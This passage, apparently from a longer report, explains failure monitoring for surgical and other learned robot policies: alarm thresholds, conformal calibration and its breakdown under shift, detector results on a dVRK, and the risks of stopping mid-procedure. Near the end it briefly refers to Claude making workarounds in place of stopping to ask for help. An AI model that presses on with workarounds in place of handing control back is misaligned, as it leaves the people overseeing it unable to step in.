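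In the task he showed, a humanoid robot had to remove bottles and other objects left after a procedure, but it did not perform any surgery. The researchers tried many variations in the digital room, chose one version of the software, and ran it on a physical robot in a mock operating room. The account gives no success rates, so it shows how such testing works but not how well the digital room predicts failures.

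A replica of this kind is well suited to testing changes in viewpoint, lighting and equipment placement, but it contains no information about how a particular patient's tissue stretches or bleeds. Unberath said that tests of a robot that makes its own decisions must cover the range of anatomy as well as rooms and scenarios.

### How a monitor raises an alarm

No set of tests will include every patient, so a robot also needs some way to notice trouble as it happens. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) gives the usual definitions. At each step $t$, software calculates a failure score $s_t$. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score reaches a threshold $h$:

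$$t_{\text{det}} = \min\{t : s_t \ge h\}.$$

The failure time is the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake or gets so stuck that someone has to step in. An alarm has to come before that moment to serve as a warning, since a later one can only limit the damage.

Some scores measure unfamiliarity, using a model trained only on successful runs. Others estimate the chance of failure from labelled successes and failures. One such method, SAFE, uses the internal activity of the policy's network. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) instead checks whether the policy's successive plans agree and whether the task is progressing. The progress check can catch a policy that confidently repeats a movement without advancing the task.

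An unfamiliar scene does not always make a policy fail. For example, the monitor may rate a new surgical drape as very unfamiliar even though the drape does not affect the policy's performance. A policy that cuts the tube on the left may also fail in a scene where every part of the image looks ordinary.

### Setting the threshold with 19 runs

Conformal prediction is a common way to choose the threshold. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used it for a monitor on a surgical robot. They recorded 19 successful runs of a policy, noted the highest score in each, and sorted those 19 peaks. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ with $N$ runs, the threshold is the peak at position

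$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With $N = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is position 19, the highest peak, say 7.4. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

Suppose the next patient bleeds more than any in the 19 runs, and the blood raises every score by 2 without making the policy perform worse. If eight of the 19 peaks were above 5.4, about eight in 19 successful runs would now set off the alarm, a false-alarm rate of 42%. The calculation relied on the new run being interchangeable with the old ones, so it does not hold under distribution shift.

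A shift that lowers the scores may be more dangerous. If dim light hides detail and takes 2 points off every score, a failure that would have reached 8 reaches only 6, and the monitor raises no alarm. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate can be well above 5%, because the 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that a team might record. About one set in seven ($0.9^{19} \approx 0.135$) would give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 10%. To lower the average to 1%, a team would need at least 99 successful runs. A policy like GR00T-H, which finished a quarter of its stitches, would need about 400 attempts to produce them.

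Developers accept different false-alarm rates. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets its threshold so that about one in ten successful runs triggers an alarm. It also points out that a monitor could get a very early average detection time by raising an alarm at the start of every run, so detection times mean little without the false-alarm rate.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make SAFE more reliable under shift. They changed scenes and instructions, ran the policy again, and used these runs to train the monitor and set its threshold. With $\pi_0$ on a real robot, the monitor's average F1 score, which reflects both missed failures and false alarms, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But the policy failed so often that predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. With another policy, $\pi_0$-FAST, the score rose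 from 0.75 to 0.81, against 0.77 for always predicting failure.

The changed runs therefore helped, but they did not always make the monitor worth having. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shift and may still do badly on changes unlike those they used.

### Detectors tested on a surgical robot

Huang and colleagues tested their monitor on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones across four tasks. The robot picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post in simulation, and a real dVRK retracted artificial tissue and inserted a shunt, a small tube. The monitor was trained on successful demonstrations to predict, from four recent images and the robot's next four commands, what the camera should then show. Its score measures how unusual the real image is compared with that prediction.

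| | Camera on the instrument | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| All failures detected | 95.6% | 46.2% |
| Failures that occurred naturally | 87.8% | 20.0% |
| Failures that the researchers caused | 98.7% | 56.5% |
| False alarms | 2 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

From the instrument camera's view, the best of the other methods caught only 61.9% of failures with the same number of false alarms. Measuring disagreement among three copies of the policy caught 32.2%, which suggests that a policy's own uncertainty is a weak sign of failure. A general vision-language model given the same view caught 17.8% and raised false alarms in 16.2% of successful runs.

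With the fixed camera, which is closer to current hospital equipment, the monitor missed four in five of the failures that the policy produced by itself. If a policy fails in 5% of runs, about one run in 450 would end in an unnoticed failure with 95.6% detection, compared with one in 25 with 20% detection. Adding a second score, which judges single images, raised overall detection from the fixed camera to 64.1%, still without a false alarm.

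Most alarms came after the failure had begun, with an average delay of 0.98 seconds. The delay was 0.07 seconds when the robot lost its grip on tissue, but 3.4 seconds when a needle started in an unusual place. A dropped needle can still be recovered after a one-second delay, but scissors can close in less time than that.

The test covered some external shifts, including unusual starting positions, restrained tissue and blood added to the images. It did not cover unusual anatomy, and all the tissue was synthetic. This monitor might well fail to flag a robot that approached an artery instead of a duct, because the instrument would move as commanded, the tissue would respond as usual, and the next image would match the prediction. To catch that error, a person or a system with different training data would have to check separately which structure is which.

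### What happens after the alarm

Huang and colleagues' system detects failures but does not recover from them. For a tabletop robot, the simplest response is to stop moving. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* found that pausing after a disturbance raised average success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four policies and lowered it by 16 points for a fifth.

The four policies scored within about four points of their undisturbed results. Waiting alone should not have worked this well, because a pause does not put a moved object back, and the same policies often failed when an object had moved before the run began. The pause may have weakened some of the disturbances. Replaying movements recorded in an undisturbed run made all five policies worse, by 17 to 41 points.

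A surgical robot can harm the patient by stopping. If it freezes while pulling on bowel, it keeps pulling while the patient's breathing moves the tissue against the instrument, but letting go may drop tissue over a bleeding vessel. When a needle is halfway through a wound, either holding on or backing out could tear the edge. An open vessel keeps bleeding while the robot waits. The safest response depends on the stage of the operation, which the rabbit team's software could not recognise in live animals.

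A handover also takes time. The monitor has to raise the alarm, and the surgeon then has to notice it, understand the scene and take the controls. Software limits on force or electric current, like the interlock in the rabbit trials, act faster but can only prevent hazards that an engineer has specified. A practical system might plan stops before irreversible steps, for example by requiring the surgeon's approval before every clip or cut.

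A software agent is usually easier to stop than a surgical robot. A half-written file can wait overnight, and a person can read the record of earlier steps before deciding what to do. Stopping is harder when the agent has moved half the records in a database or taken a payment without placing the order. Developers can often group such steps so that either all of them take effect or none do, but a surgical robot can't reverse a cut this way.

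Stopping in time is a separate skill that agents do not reliably show. A cloned agent learns to ask for help as it learns any other action, so it will seldom ask if the people in its demonstrations always had what they needed. Claude's workarounds and the cloned agents' trouble with missing tools are both consistent with this explanation, though neither measures how often an agent asks for help when it should.

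Surgical recordings may have the same gap. When surgeons meet confusing anatomy, they may pause, call a colleague or switch to open surgery. A dataset that keeps only completed robotic tasks leaves out these examples of experts deciding not to continue. Keeping and labelling them would give a policy some demonstrations of when to hand over control, but a monitor would still have to cover cases where no surgeon had stopped.
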